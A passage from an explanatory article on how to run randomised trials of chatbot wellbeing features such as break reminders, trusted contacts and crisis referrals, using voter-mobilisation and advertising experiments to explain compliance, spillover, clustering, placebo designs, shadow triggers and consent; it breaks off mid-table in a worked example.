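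Almost nobody in the control group will see this pop-up, but control users can still get similar advice. OpenAI lists suggestions to step away after extended use among the ways ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, and most phones have a timer. Getting advice from these sources doesn't count as receiving the pop-up, so it doesn't lower the uptake rate. But it does mean that the experiment measures the effect of adding a pop-up to whatever advice people already get.

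*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch trial that recruited visitors to the helpline's website whose answers to a self-test showed severe suicidal thoughts and who were not very likely to make contact. The trial randomly assigned 610 people to a short message tailored to each person's reason for holding back, such as thinking their problems weren't serious enough, and 612 to the site's general advice. Everyone who finished then chose between a button marked "exit" and one that led to the helpline.

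In the tailored group, 33.1% clicked the helpline link, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference well within chance. Both groups got a referral, so the trial tested the tailoring and can't show whether a referral works. Clicks also don't show whether anyone talked to a counsellor, and because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers could not see who called afterwards. The tailored group rated themselves as more likely to make contact later, but this is weaker evidence than a call. The percentages cover only people who reached the end, and 241 people in the tailored group left early, compared with 209 in the control group. If the message caused some of them to leave, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

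### Tools offered to the user

A dashboard or a trusted contact has no effect until the user chooses to use it, so the evaluator randomises an invitation. Receipt then needs a definition for each tool. For Claude's Reflect dashboard, it can be defined simply as opening the Reflect page. Anthropic generates a recap only when the user does this, so each recap records a visit.

Claude's break reminders need a separate record because a user can set them without opening the recap, according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. A reminder appears only after the user has spent the chosen amount of time with Claude, and the user can then stop, snooze it or dismiss it. Someone who sets a three-hour limit and never reaches it has accepted the offer but received no reminder. The company also needs a reliable measure of time spent on Claude for both groups. According to Engadget's *How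 to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*, Anthropic had no internal system for measuring this when it began work on the dashboard.

Receipt of Trusted Contact could mean that the user names a friend, that the friend accepts, or that the friend gets an alert. A user who knows that a friend may hear about a conversation might talk to the friend sooner, or take the subject to another chatbot, long before any alert. Receipt should therefore start no later than the friend's acceptance, which activates the feature. Even this may be too late if the invitation alone prompts someone to ring a friend. In that case the exclusion restriction fails, and the ITT is the only estimate worth reporting.

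Any adult can find Trusted Contact in the settings, so some control users will enrol without an invitation. Suppose 6% of invited users enrol and 2% of the others do. The uptake rate is then four percentage points, and the CACE is the average effect on people who enrolled because they were invited. It leaves out the 2% who would enrol anyway, who may well be the most worried about themselves.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes parental controls in which a parent links their account to a teenager's by email invitation. An evaluator would assign the prompt to the parent but measure the teenager's behaviour, so the unit of assignment has to be the pair.

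### Guidance inside the model's replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes training the default model to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and guide people towards professional care. A company can test a change like this by giving a random half of users the new model. It is then assigning an entire model, whose responses may also differ in tone, length and warmth. The ITT is still valid as the effect of switching models. A CACE for the guidance alone would require that no other difference between the models affects the outcome, which is hard to believe.

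Receipt is also harder to log. The software knows when it has displayed a pop-up, but somebody has to judge whether a paragraph of advice amounts to a referral. At scale that means an automated classifier, which makes mistakes. Let s be the share of users with a real referral whom the classifier flags, and t the share of users without one whom it correctly leaves unflagged. If both are the same in the two groups, then:

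measured uptake rate = (s + t − 1) × true uptake rate

With s = 0.7 and t = 0.95, the measured uptake rate is 65% of the true one. If true uptake is 20 points and the ITT is 1 point, the CACE is 5 points, but the analyst will measure uptake of 13 points and report a CACE of 7.7. A less accurate classifier would lower measured uptake further and inflate the estimate more.

Control users will often receive the guidance anyway. The older model refers some people to helplines, and OpenAI expanded access to hotlines in the same round of changes. OpenAI also reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a control user in distress could end up talking to the model on trial. The evaluator would need to turn this rerouting off or count it.

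### Assignment, receipt and behaviour as separate effects

For a break reminder, the ITT is the effect of assignment on chatbot use, and the CACE is the effect of receipt. Neither measures the effect of the behaviour, such as how using the chatbot less affects a person's sleep or loneliness.

Turnout researchers also study the effect of a behaviour when they ask whether voting once makes a person more likely to vote again. They cannot assign people to vote, but they can assign them to a reminder and track whether they vote in the next election. Coppock and Green (2016), in *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, divide the reminder's effect on turnout in the later election by its effect on turnout in the first. This is the same division as before, with voting in place of contact, so the compliers are now people who voted in the first election only because of the reminder. J-PAL's *Voting and Habit Formation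 in the United States* reports that in New Haven, voting in 1998 raised the chance of voting in 1999 by 46.7 percentage points among people whom the visits and postcards had brought to the polls.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, estimated an effect of this kind for AI assistants. They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who used it for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned half to go without AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and people who kept to the two weeks got an $80 bonus. The extension also checked ChatGPT's list of recent conversations, which covers every device, so the researchers could detect ChatGPT use on phones. They relied on participants to report using other assistants there.

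Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person, but the researchers found no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being. The evidence for less loneliness is decent but still fairly fragile, because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

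These are effects of assignment, because some people broke the rules. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished, 214 (81%) complied fully. Dividing 0.1 by 0.81 gives an effect of about 0.12 for two full weeks without AI. If everyone who dropped out had also broken the rules, compliance would be 70% and the effect 0.14. Both figures are probably a little high, because the calculation assumes that anyone who broke the rules never stopped using AI, when someone who lapsed once on the twelfth day had still spent most of the two weeks without it.

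### Why a break reminder is a weak instrument

A payment and a blocked browser got about four in five people to stop entirely. Reminders have a much smaller effect. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that when TikTok tested a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes, it found that teenagers' use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a cut of 1.4%.

Suppose a chatbot reminder did as well, and that loneliness falls in proportion to use, by 0.12 standard deviations for someone who stops completely. The reminder would then reduce average loneliness by about 0.0017 standard deviations. Even with 700,000 people in each group, the standard error of a simple comparison would be as large as the effect.

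Coppock and Green's data from Michigan show the same problem in a real trial. Before the August 2006 primary, about 37,000 people got a letter that appealed to civic duty, and a similar number got one that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an updated list afterwards. The civic duty letter raised turnout by 1.8 points and the neighbours letter by 8.3. Coppock and Green then used each letter to estimate how much voting in August raised turnout that November:

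| Letter | Effect on August turnout | Estimated effect of voting in August | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civic duty | 1.8 points | 4.1 points | 10.5 points |
| Neighbours | 8.3 points | 12.8 points | 2.2 points |

Before division, the two standard errors are almost the same, about 0.19 and 0.18 points. Nearly all the difference in the table comes from dividing by 0.018 instead of 0.083.

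The reminder could also affect loneliness without changing how long anyone chats. Some users may find it kind, and others may feel told off. Either reaction would break the exclusion restriction, and dividing by 0.014 would make the direct effect about 70 times larger. To learn how using AI less affects people, researchers need an encouragement as strong as the payment Zhao and colleagues offered.

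### Who needs which effect

Like a campaign with a list of names, a regulator or company deciding on a rollout needs the ITT. In an invented example, a reminder after 90 minutes reaches 8% of users and makes 2% of those stop, while a reminder after three hours reaches 1% and makes 6% of those stop. The CACE is higher for the three-hour reminder, but the ITT is 0.16 percentage points for the 90-minute reminder and 0.06 for the three-hour one, so the 90-minute reminder changes the behaviour of more people.

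A designer who wants to improve the wording needs the CACE, because the ITT can change with how many people have long sessions that month. The designer should compare wordings at the same interval, since people still chatting after three hours are a different group from people still chatting after 90 minutes.

Legislators who require break reminders also assume that spending less time chatting is good for people. Neither the ITT nor the CACE on chatting time can confirm this. The deactivation experiment offers some support, at least for loneliness, but its participants gave up AI assistants completely for two weeks, while a reminder that works may only lead someone to log off an hour earlier.

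## Choosing whom to randomise and what the control group receives

In New Haven, Gerber and Green randomised households instead of individual voters, because others in the household might overhear a canvasser talking to one person on the doorstep. A software company can choose from more kinds of unit. Smaller units are more numerous, which makes the estimate more precise, but one person can easily end up in both groups.

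| Unit | Example | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | Half of replies about homework suggest a study mode | Earlier replies influence later ones |
| Session | Half of long sessions show a break reminder | Monday's reminder affects Tuesday's session |
| Account | Half of accounts get the reminder | One person has several accounts, or several people share one |
| Person | All of a person's accounts go in one group | The company can't always tell which accounts belong together |
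| Household | Everyone at an address goes in one group | Housemates are alike, which costs precision |
| School or firm | Everyone on one licence goes in one group | There are few of them, and they differ widely |

Randomising messages or sessions works only if the effect of a warning or nudge ends with that message or session. A language model's reply depends on the conversation so far, so advice in one reply influences the next, and a product with memory can carry it into later chats. Reminders also change the number of sessions. Suppose a user who would have chatted for three hours stops at a reminder after 90 minutes, then comes back for another 90. The average session is half as long, but the user still spends three hours chatting.

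Companies commonly randomise by account. A program turns the account's ID and a code for the experiment into an effectively random number, which stays the same, so the user sees the same version at every login. People with second accounts may see both versions, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. If 20% of accounts belong to such people, and half of their other accounts show the reminder, one control account in ten belongs to someone who has seen it elsewhere. If seeing it anywhere has the full effect, the trial will measure only 90% of that effect. A user who moves to an account without reminders distorts the result more, because the first account's log shows a fall in use even though the person's total use hasn't fallen.

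Shared accounts cause a different problem. On a family tablet with one login, a reminder triggered by three hours of use may appear after a child has chatted for two hours and the father for one, and it reaches whoever is holding the tablet.

Ensuring that each person is assigned exactly once takes some work. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) e-mailed people listed in the voter files of three states, and each invitation to its AI chat platform had a single-use sign-up code, which makes it hard for one person to join twice. But of the 4.97 million people invited, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, and they were more politically engaged than registered voters in general. A company that runs a trial on its existing users avoids this loss, but it has to link accounts by phone number, payment card or device, and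 will miss some duplicates.

### What passes between housemates

Interference, where one person's assignment changes another person's outcome, is a problem even with a perfect list of people. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, measured it within households. Before the 2002 congressional primaries, he randomly assigned households with two registered voters in Denver and Minneapolis to one of three groups. In the first, canvassers urged whoever opened the door to vote. In the second, they gave that person a pitch for recycling, and the third group got no visit. The recycling group let Nickerson compare people who answered the door and heard the appeal to vote with people who answered and heard the recycling pitch. He could also compare the housemates who hadn't come to the door in each group.

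*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among people who answered the door, turnout was 9.8 percentage points higher after the voting appeal than after the recycling pitch. Among their housemates it was about 6 points higher, so roughly 60% of the effect passed to the housemates. That percentage is imprecise. *Mechanisms of Spillover Effects* (Imai, 2020) puts the sample at 956 households. Even if canvassers had reached all of them and split them evenly between the two messages, the standard error of each turnout difference would be about three points.

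When canvassing one person affects whether a housemate votes, the housemate may simply have overheard the canvasser. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis of Contagion Effects in Randomized Placebo-Controlled Trials*, reanalysed a placebo-controlled trial to separate that route from contagion, in which the first person's decision to vote changes the housemate's. They found robust contagion among some households.

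A text message is harder to overhear, and it is the closest treatment in this literature to a pop-up on someone's phone. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues texted reminders to young Danes before elections in 2013 and 2014 (*How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, 2017). About 30% of the effect seemed to reach other people in the household, including parents, but the researchers found no sign of it in parents who lived elsewhere. The direct effects were small, and the researchers could not be certain that anything had spilled over.

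*Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyses an experiment in Birmingham, England, in which callers tried to phone one randomly chosen member of each treated two-voter household. The call raised turnout by about 7 percentage points among the people who took it and by about 10 among their housemates. It is hard to see why a message would work better second-hand, so the safest reading is that some of the effect passes to housemates, but the proportion is not well known.

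A break reminder probably spills over to other people less than a voting appeal does. In the Danish survey, about 60% of voters went to the polling station with another voter, usually a relative they lived with, and people don't end chatbot sessions together in the same way. But spillover also happens outside voting. *Contagion in social attitudes about prejudice* (2018) reports that a doorstep conversation meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people probably also reduced it in other members of the household who didn't take part.

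Suppose a reminder did pass between housemates at Nickerson's rates, adding 9.8 points to the chance that the person who sees it logs off by midnight and 6 points to the other person's chance. The estimate would then depend on how the company had assigned them:

- If it gave the reminder to exactly one person in each pair and compared the two, the difference would be 3.8 points.
- If it assigned each person by a separate coin toss, half of each group would have a housemate with the reminder. The spillover would cancel, leaving 9.8 points.
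- If it assigned whole households, each person would get both effects, or 15.8 points if they simply add up.

Only the last figure predicts what would happen if the company launched the reminder for everyone, so a company that expects much spillover should randomise households.

### Randomising groups and what it costs

Assigning a group together is called cluster randomisation. It costs precision because people in the same group resemble each other, so each extra member adds less new information than a stranger would. With m people in every group, the standard error grows by a factor of

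√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike group members are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. For two-person households with ρ = 0.4, the factor is 1.18. That is a modest price for removing most interference. Schools are another matter. If 20 schools have 500 students each and ρ is only 0.05, the factor is 5.1. For a behaviour that half of students show, a trial with 10,000 students assigned one by one has a standard error of 1 point, and the same trial by school has one of about 5 points.

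With few groups, chance can also leave the two sides quite different from the start. *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies* (Hansen and Bowers, 2008) describes a British trial that gave new systems for reviewing heart patients to 14 of 21 clinics. One clinic had 38 heart patients and had adequately assessed 6, while another had 138 and had adequately assessed 68. To make the two sides more alike, the researchers sorted the clinics into three blocks by how well they had been assessing patients, and randomised within each block. Hansen and Bowers calculated that blocking by size would have balanced assessment rates nearly as well and some other measures much better. An AI company randomising 21 business customers would also have to choose which characteristic to block by.

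The analysis also has to account for the groups. *The Reach of Treatment Effects* (2026) does this for the Michigan letters that listed neighbours' voting records by counting the turnout rate of each of the 119,999 households as one observation. Another solution is to use only one person from each household. *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment* (2005), by Arceneaux, Gerber and Green, describes a trial of paid phone calls in Iowa and Michigan that assigned one representative from every two-voter household and ignored the other voter.

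An evaluator may also want to measure spillover itself, for instance whether homework prompts change the habits of classmates who never see them. A two-stage design does this by randomly choosing what share of each group to treat, then randomly choosing which people in the group to treat. In a cash-transfer experiment in Kenya that Aronow and colleagues discuss, half the households in randomly chosen villages got about $400. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month and their neighbours who got nothing $188, a gap of $47. But households in villages with no transfers were consuming $217. Compared with those households, recipients were consuming only $18 more a month, and their neighbours $29 less.

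A trial inside a single school would have produced only the equivalent of the $47. If students who see the prompts pass answers to classmates who don't, or share ways to dismiss the prompts, the evaluator needs some schools where nobody sees the prompts.

### What went wrong in New Haven

A sound design can still be carried out incorrectly. In New Haven, the phone bank mixed up the lists after the random draw. An AI company could make a similar mistake if the server that assigns users and the app that shows the reminder used different versions of a list.

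From the original data, Imai estimated that a call cut turnout by 27 percentage points in single-voter households, though the estimate for two-voter households was slightly positive. So large a drop is an absurd result for a reminder to vote, and it was one sign of trouble. Another was that the groups changed size. The original file listed 10,800 people assigned to no message and the corrected file listed 10,582, although a mix-up over which call people got should not have affected anyone assigned to no message. Imai was right to ask for an explanation.

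His statistical evidence is less convincing, because his test ignored households. Hansen and Bowers checked how much this matters by having a computer repeat the draw a million times, picking 5,275 of the 23,450 households each time. The two groups differed by at least as much as the real ones in 39% of draws for voting in 1996 and in 31% for one measure of age, so neither real difference was unusual. The formula that ignores households gives 23% and 6%.

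Randomising by household can't explain all of the imbalance, because the imbalance that first alarmed Imai was in single-voter households, where drawing a household is the same as drawing a voter. Errors in the original file may account for some of it. Gerber and Green's simulations cast doubt on his test even when voters are drawn one at a time.

### Checks for a software trial

A software company can run the same checks before anyone looks at the results. The easiest is to count the users in each group. Suppose a program should split a million users evenly, but the log contains 501,500 in one group and 498,500 in the other. A fair split would typically miss 500,000 by only about 500, and would miss by 1,500 or more in about one trial in 370. Engineers call such an imbalance a sample ratio mismatch. A likely cause is that the new version crashes on some old phones before it can log anything,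 and people with old phones probably differ from other users. The company should find the fault and rerun the trial, because no adjustment can reliably restore users who are missing from the log.

The count has to include everyone assigned, not only those who reached a later screen. Unequal numbers at a later stage, as in the Dutch helpline trial, don't show that the randomisation failed, because the message may have caused them.

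The next check is whether the groups are balanced on past behaviour, which for a break reminder means time spent chatting in the month before assignment. Arceneaux and colleagues reported this comparison for their phone experiment. In one part of Iowa, 73.2% of the treatment group and 73.4% of the control group had voted in 2000, and the other traits were as close. Checking twenty traits separately will produce about one "significant" difference by chance, so a single test of all of them together is better. That test must suit the sample, though. With 100 households and 38 measures, Hansen and Bowers found that a common version gave a false alarm in almost 40% of random draws instead of the intended 5%. Rerunning the real assignment program a thousand times and seeing where the actual draw falls among the results avoids that problem.

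Many companies also run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same product for a week and any difference beyond chance points to a fault in the system. None of these checks shows whether users saw the right thing. Arceneaux and his co-authors listened in on calls to check that both phone banks read the script the same way. Similarly, a software team can open the app on a few test accounts in each group and confirm that no control account ever logs a reminder.

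### What the control group gets

A control group can get the product with no reminder, the existing reminder, a reminder with different wording or timing, or the new reminder at a later date. The choice determines what the trial measures. Only a comparison with a group that gets no reminder measures the effect of reminding people. If the control group gets the existing reminder, the trial measures how much the new one improves on it, and a result near zero, like the Dutch trial's, can mean that both reminders work or that neither does.

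When testing the timing of reminders, the evaluator should compare everyone assigned to one interval with everyone assigned to the other, because people who see a reminder after three hours differ from those who see one after 90 minutes.

Launching in random order suits a company that has already decided to give everyone the reminder. The company randomly divides its users into, say, four equal waves and switches on the reminder for one wave a week. The share of users with the reminder rises from a quarter in the first week to three quarters in the third, and from the fourth week there is no control group. The evaluator compares users who have the reminder with users still waiting for it in the same week, because comparing each wave with its own past would mix up the effect of the reminder with the effects of exam season or a new model's release.

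The design measures at most three weeks of effect, so it would miss people starting to ignore the reminder in the second month. Users who know that a feature is coming may also change their behaviour early. The company can measure longer-term effects by leaving a random 5% of users without the reminder for a year. For the same total number of users, the standard error is then about 2.3 times that of an even split, which is acceptable for a product with millions of users.

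### When the law requires the reminder

Once the law requires a notice, an operator can't legally withhold it from a control group, but it can still randomise other things. New York's notice doesn't have to mention breaks, so an operator there could show it to everyone and add a suggestion to take a break for a randomly chosen half, or compare showing the notice every three hours with every 90 minutes. In California, an operator could still randomise break reminders among adults and, for minors, compare wordings that all include what the law requires.

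A trial in a state without a rule could still include a group with no reminder. The company should randomise users within that state, because comparing New Yorkers with Ohioans would bring back selection bias, since the two populations differ in many ways besides their chatbot laws.

The best chance to randomise comes before the law takes effect. If a company has six months to comply, it can switch the notice on for users in random order during those months and still reach everyone by the deadline. Legislators could make this more useful by randomly assigning users earlier or later start dates and requiring companies to publish the comparison. Some people would get a notice of unproven value a few months later, but the legislature would learn whether to keep it.

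### When withholding would be wrong

Crisis referrals are different because being wrong could do much more harm. Medical researchers usually regard equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better, as a condition for a randomised trial. Nobody has shown how much a helpline number in a chat window helps, but few clinicians would think it an open question whether to give one to a suicidal person. If the number does help, some people in a control group without it could die. In New York, withholding it would also be illegal.

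A company can still learn a good deal without withholding a referral from anyone. It can compare two referrals, such as a phone number and a button that starts a chat with a counsellor. It can also give everyone the standard referral and randomise who receives an addition, such as an invitation to set up a trusted contact.

The company can also test referrals in conversations that currently get none. Automated monitoring gives each conversation some kind of risk score, and the product acts only above a threshold. The company could lower the threshold for a random half of users, so that some people with borderline scores get a referral. Nobody gets less help than before, and the comparison includes people without a referral. The result applies only to borderline cases, though, and a referral may help people in greater danger more or less. The lower threshold could also do harm if it makes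 people feel watched and they stop confiding, so the trial needs someone outside the product team who can stop it early.

### Consent and ethics review

US federal rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, cover federally funded research, and most universities apply them more widely. A company that tests its own product with its own money generally falls outside them. This gap became notorious in 2014, when two Cornell researchers and a Facebook data scientist published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether emotions spread. Facebook treated agreement to its terms of use as consent. Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether participants had consented and been able to opt out.

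Critics of such experiments object that accepting terms of use isn't agreeing to be a research subject, and that hardly anyone reads the terms. Defenders reply that companies change their products every week without asking, and that changing a product for everyone without a control group is also an experiment on users, but one from which nobody learns anything. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Meyer considers this a mistake that discourages learning.

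The defenders are largely right about break reminders. The company could lawfully give either version to everybody, and the likely harm of either is small. Asking each user for consent would also spoil the trial, because people who have just read about a study of their chatting time may chat less in both groups, and those who agree are unlikely to be typical. The Common Rule lets review boards waive consent when the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. A reasonable standard would be for a company to announce publicly that it runs such trials, make it easy to opt out, and publish the results, including unwelcome ones.

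That argument weakens as the stakes rise. Facebook was trying to change how people felt, which few users would expect from a product test. Minors and people in distress are less able to protect themselves, and a company has an interest in finding that its warnings work and don't reduce use too much. Trials with these users need approval from reviewers whom the company cannot overrule, and a stopping rule written before the first user is assigned. For teenagers, the reviewers should also decide whether to ask parents for consent. Requiring it would leave out teenagers whose parents don't know they use the chatbot, and some of them may need the warning most.

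## Recording which control users would have been reached

The New Haven data give the turnout of the reachable controls only by subtraction, because nobody knew which people in the control group would have opened the door. This estimate is unreliable when canvassers reach few people, because a small error in the control group's total turnout becomes a large error in the estimate for the reachable controls. An evaluator can avoid the subtraction by identifying the reachable controls directly, with an unrelated message at the door or an entry in a software log.

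### Three analyses of one canvass

The 2002 canvass that Nickerson used to study housemates also shows how much precision an unrelated message can add. In Denver he divided 8,311 households into areas of roughly 60 houses and, within each area, randomly assigned them to a voting appeal, a recycling pitch or no visit. Rain cancelled two days of canvassing, and on the other days the few volunteers who came worked slowly and for short periods. They got to fewer than a third of the areas, and where they knocked they reached about 17% of the people on their list, roughly 280 for each message.

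Of the people who heard the appeal to vote, 48% voted, compared with 39% of those who heard about recycling. The estimated effect is therefore 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. This difference doesn't need to be divided by an uptake rate, because everyone in the comparison opened the door and listened.

Nickerson also analysed the canvass in the conventional way, comparing everyone assigned to the voting appeal with everyone assigned to no visit and dividing by the contact rate. He did this once for the areas the volunteers got to and once for the whole list:

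| Comparison | People | Contact rate | Effect of a conversation | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached with voting appeal v. reached with recycling pitch | 562 | 100% | 8.6 points | 4.1 points |
| Assigned v. no visit, areas attempted | 3,398 | 16.7% | 13.2 points | 10.0 points |
| Assigned v. no visit, whole list | 11,080 | 5.1% | 17.7 points | 18.2 points |

The smallest comparison is the most precise. In the attempted areas, five out of six people assigned to the voting appeal never heard it, so they add chance variation to the result and no information about the appeal. Suppose each group has n people, the contact rate is c and the outcome has standard deviation s. Then:

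standard error, conventional design = s × √(2/n) / c

standard error, placebo design = s × √(2/(c × n))

The conventional standard error is larger by a factor of 1/√c, where c is the contact rate. At a contact rate of 16.7%, this factor is 2.4, which matches the ratio of 10.0 to 4.1 in the table.

This comparison slightly overstates the placebo design's advantage, because the volunteers spent half their conversations on recycling and could have used that time to deliver twice as many voting appeals. Nickerson calculates that, for the same number of conversations and an even split, the placebo design is more precise whenever the contact rate is below 50%. Most canvasses have contact rates well below that, and so do most break reminders.

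### What a placebo has to satisfy

The comparison in Denver is fair only if the recycling pitch and the voting appeal reached the same kind of people, the recycling pitch had no effect on voting, and any people who broke off early were of the same kind in both groups.

Nickerson points out that these conditions conflict. To find out whether a political documentary changes people's views, a researcher might show the placebo group the romantic comedy *Shakespeare in Love*. The film is unlikely to change anyone's politics, but the people who sit through it differ from those who sit through a political documentary. Another political documentary would draw a similar audience but might change their views. Canvassing is easier, because people decide whether to open the door before they know what the visitor wants.

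Lin, Green and Coppock (2016), in *Standard operating procedures for Don Green's lab at Columbia*, set out how to check a placebo. The same staff should deliver both messages, ideally without knowing which one a person is due to hear until that person has answered. The researchers then test whether the two groups have equal contact rates, whether the people reached in each have similar backgrounds, and whether the people nobody reached had the same outcomes. If any check fails, the lab returns to the conventional analysis, using assignment as the instrument. Each of the three tests gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so roughly one sound trial in seven would lose its extra precision unnecessarily.

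### Adding a group that gets nothing

*Baseline, Placebo, and Treatment* (Gerber, Green and colleagues, 2010) recommends using two control groups, one that gets a placebo and a baseline group that gets nothing. The paper illustrates the design with prerecorded phone calls and estimates the effect by maximum likelihood, which finds the turnout rates that would make the observed counts most probable. The baseline group protects the experiment if the placebo turns out to affect voting, and the placebo group protects it if the contact rate is lower than expected.

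Denver had all three groups, so there are two ways to estimate how often reachable people vote without the voting appeal. Among people who heard the appeal, 47.7% voted, so the conventional estimate of a 13.2-point effect implies a rate of 34.5% for reachable people in the untouched group. Among people reached in the recycling group, 39.1% voted. If the recycling appeal has no effect on voting, both figures estimate the same rate. The second is a direct measurement and much more precise, so a sensible average of the two is close to 39%.

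The baseline group can also reveal a faulty placebo. If turnout among everyone assigned to the recycling pitch differs from turnout in the untouched group, the pitch probably affected voting. This test is weak at Denver's contact rate, because the standard error of the estimated effect per conversation is again about 10 points. A recycling pitch that raised turnout by 15 points would probably have gone undetected. The design therefore protects better against a faulty placebo in a large trial than in a small one.

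### Shadow triggers

A campaign has to knock to learn who would answer. A chatbot company doesn't have to show anyone a message to learn whose session has passed an hour, because its app measures that anyway. It can therefore log a shadow trigger whenever a control user would have seen the intervention. For a break reminder, the app would do three things in this order:

1. Check whether the session has passed one hour, using the same code for every user.
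2. If it has, write the user's ID and the time to the log.
3. Look up the user's assignment, and show the reminder only to people assigned to it.

Writing the log entry before looking up the user's assignment keeps the two groups on the same code until the entry is made. If the lookup came first, a bug in one group's code could make the logs differ. With the entry written first, the logged users are the same kind of people in both groups, at least up to that moment. They correspond to the people in Denver who opened the door.

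Shadow triggers avoid one problem with placebos. The obvious placebo for a break reminder is a box with an unrelated message, such as a tip about searching old chats, but that box also interrupts the user. Some people will stop chatting because of any interruption, so comparing the reminder with the placebo would understate the reminder's effect.

An evaluator might still add the unrelated box as a third group to learn why a reminder works. Suppose the share of users who continue past two hours is 50% among control users with a shadow trigger, 49.2% among users who see the unrelated tip, and 48.5% among users who see the reminder. The interruption would then account for 0.8 points of the effect and the advice for 0.7.

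### Ghost ads

Advertisers ran into the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. Advertising systems show shoe advertisements to people who seem likely to buy shoes, so comparing those people with everyone else exaggerates the advertisement's effect. For years the standard remedy was to show the control group a placebo, a public service announcement that was usually for a charity, and compare the people who saw it with the people who saw the real advertisement.

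Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) explain in *Ghost Ads* why placebo advertisements stopped working. Modern advertising platforms learn who clicks on each advertisement and show it to more people like them. In their example, a shoe advertisement goes to women who read fashion sites, while the placebo, for a sea turtle charity, goes to men who read about nature. A placebo must reach the same kind of people as the advertisement being tested, but these two audiences differ before either has seen anything. The charity's advertisements also cost money.

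Johnson and his co-authors had the platform show the control group whatever it would normally show. Whenever the platform had a space to fill, it also ran a simulated auction that included the shoe advertisement. If the shoe advertisement won, the platform recorded a "ghost ad", a database entry that the user never saw. In practice the website could still reject the winning advertisement, and the platform would have a record of a rejection only in the treatment group. At Google, Johnson and his co-authors therefore ran the simulated auction for both groups and compared the people predicted to see the advertisement in each. They then divided the difference by the share of those people in the treatment group who did see it.

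They tested this on an online sports retailer advertising to people who had already looked at its products. The experiment assigned 70% of users to the treatment group. Of the 566,377 users with a predicted advertisement, 70.06% were in that group, a difference from 70% small enough to be chance. The advertisements raised visits to the retailer's site by 17% and sales by 11%. Depending on the outcome, the variance of the estimates (the square of the standard error) was 6 to 16 times smaller than in a comparison of everyone assigned.

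Only each person's first ghost ad is comparable between the groups, because seeing the real advertisement affects who is shown later ones. Some people in the treatment group buy something and the campaign stops advertising to them, while the system keeps recording ghost ads for their counterparts in the control group. The same problem would arise with a break reminder if a company automatically adjusted its timing based on users' reactions.

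### Triggered analysis

Software companies use the same idea in A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. They call it triggered analysis, and it drops every user who never reached the part of the product that differed. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Airbnb, translates between engineers' and statisticians' terms. Triggered users are compliers, untriggered users are never-takers, and the average effect on triggered users is the CACE. The assumption that only triggered users can be affected is the exclusion restriction. As in New Haven, there are usually no always-takers or defiers.

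Without triggered analysis, an experiment can log many users as exposed who never reached the feature being tested. Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis*, describe how this happens at Spotify. The mobile app often fetches all its experimental settings when it starts, to avoid flickering, and logs the user as exposed at that moment. A user who opens the app, plays one song and leaves therefore counts as exposed to a new feature at the bottom of a playlist page. A company that logged break reminders this way would count everyone who opened its chatbot as exposed.

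*When Assigned Isn't Exposed* describes a test by the furniture retailer Wayfair of AI-written summaries of customer reviews. The summaries were so far down the product page that only about 34% of shoppers scrolled to them. Both versions of the page had a reviews section, so Wayfair could use scrolling to that section to identify both the shoppers who reached the summaries and the control shoppers who would have reached them. Among about 4.2 million shoppers per group, the share who added something to their cart fell by 0.01%, well within chance. Among the 1.4 million per group who reached the reviews, it rose by 0.20%, which was statistically significant.

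Wayfair concludes that the summaries worked and that the broad comparison hid the effect. But if the summaries raised the rate by 0.20% for 34% of shoppers and did nothing to the rest, the broad comparison should have found about +0.07%. It found −0.01%, so the shoppers who never scrolled that far would need to have done about 0.12% worse. Chance could well explain this, but so could a page that loaded more slowly for everybody. Wayfair recommends testing for an effect among untriggered users, where there should be none. Here that test matters as much as the significance of the 0.20%.

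### A break reminder worked through

Suppose a company splits 400,000 users evenly and shows the treatment group a break reminder once a session passes one hour. For simplicity, each user has one session. The outcome is whether that session lasts more than two hours.

| Group | Users | Sessions past one hour | Sessions past two hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 200,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 |
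| Reminder | 200,000 | 24,000 | 11,640 |

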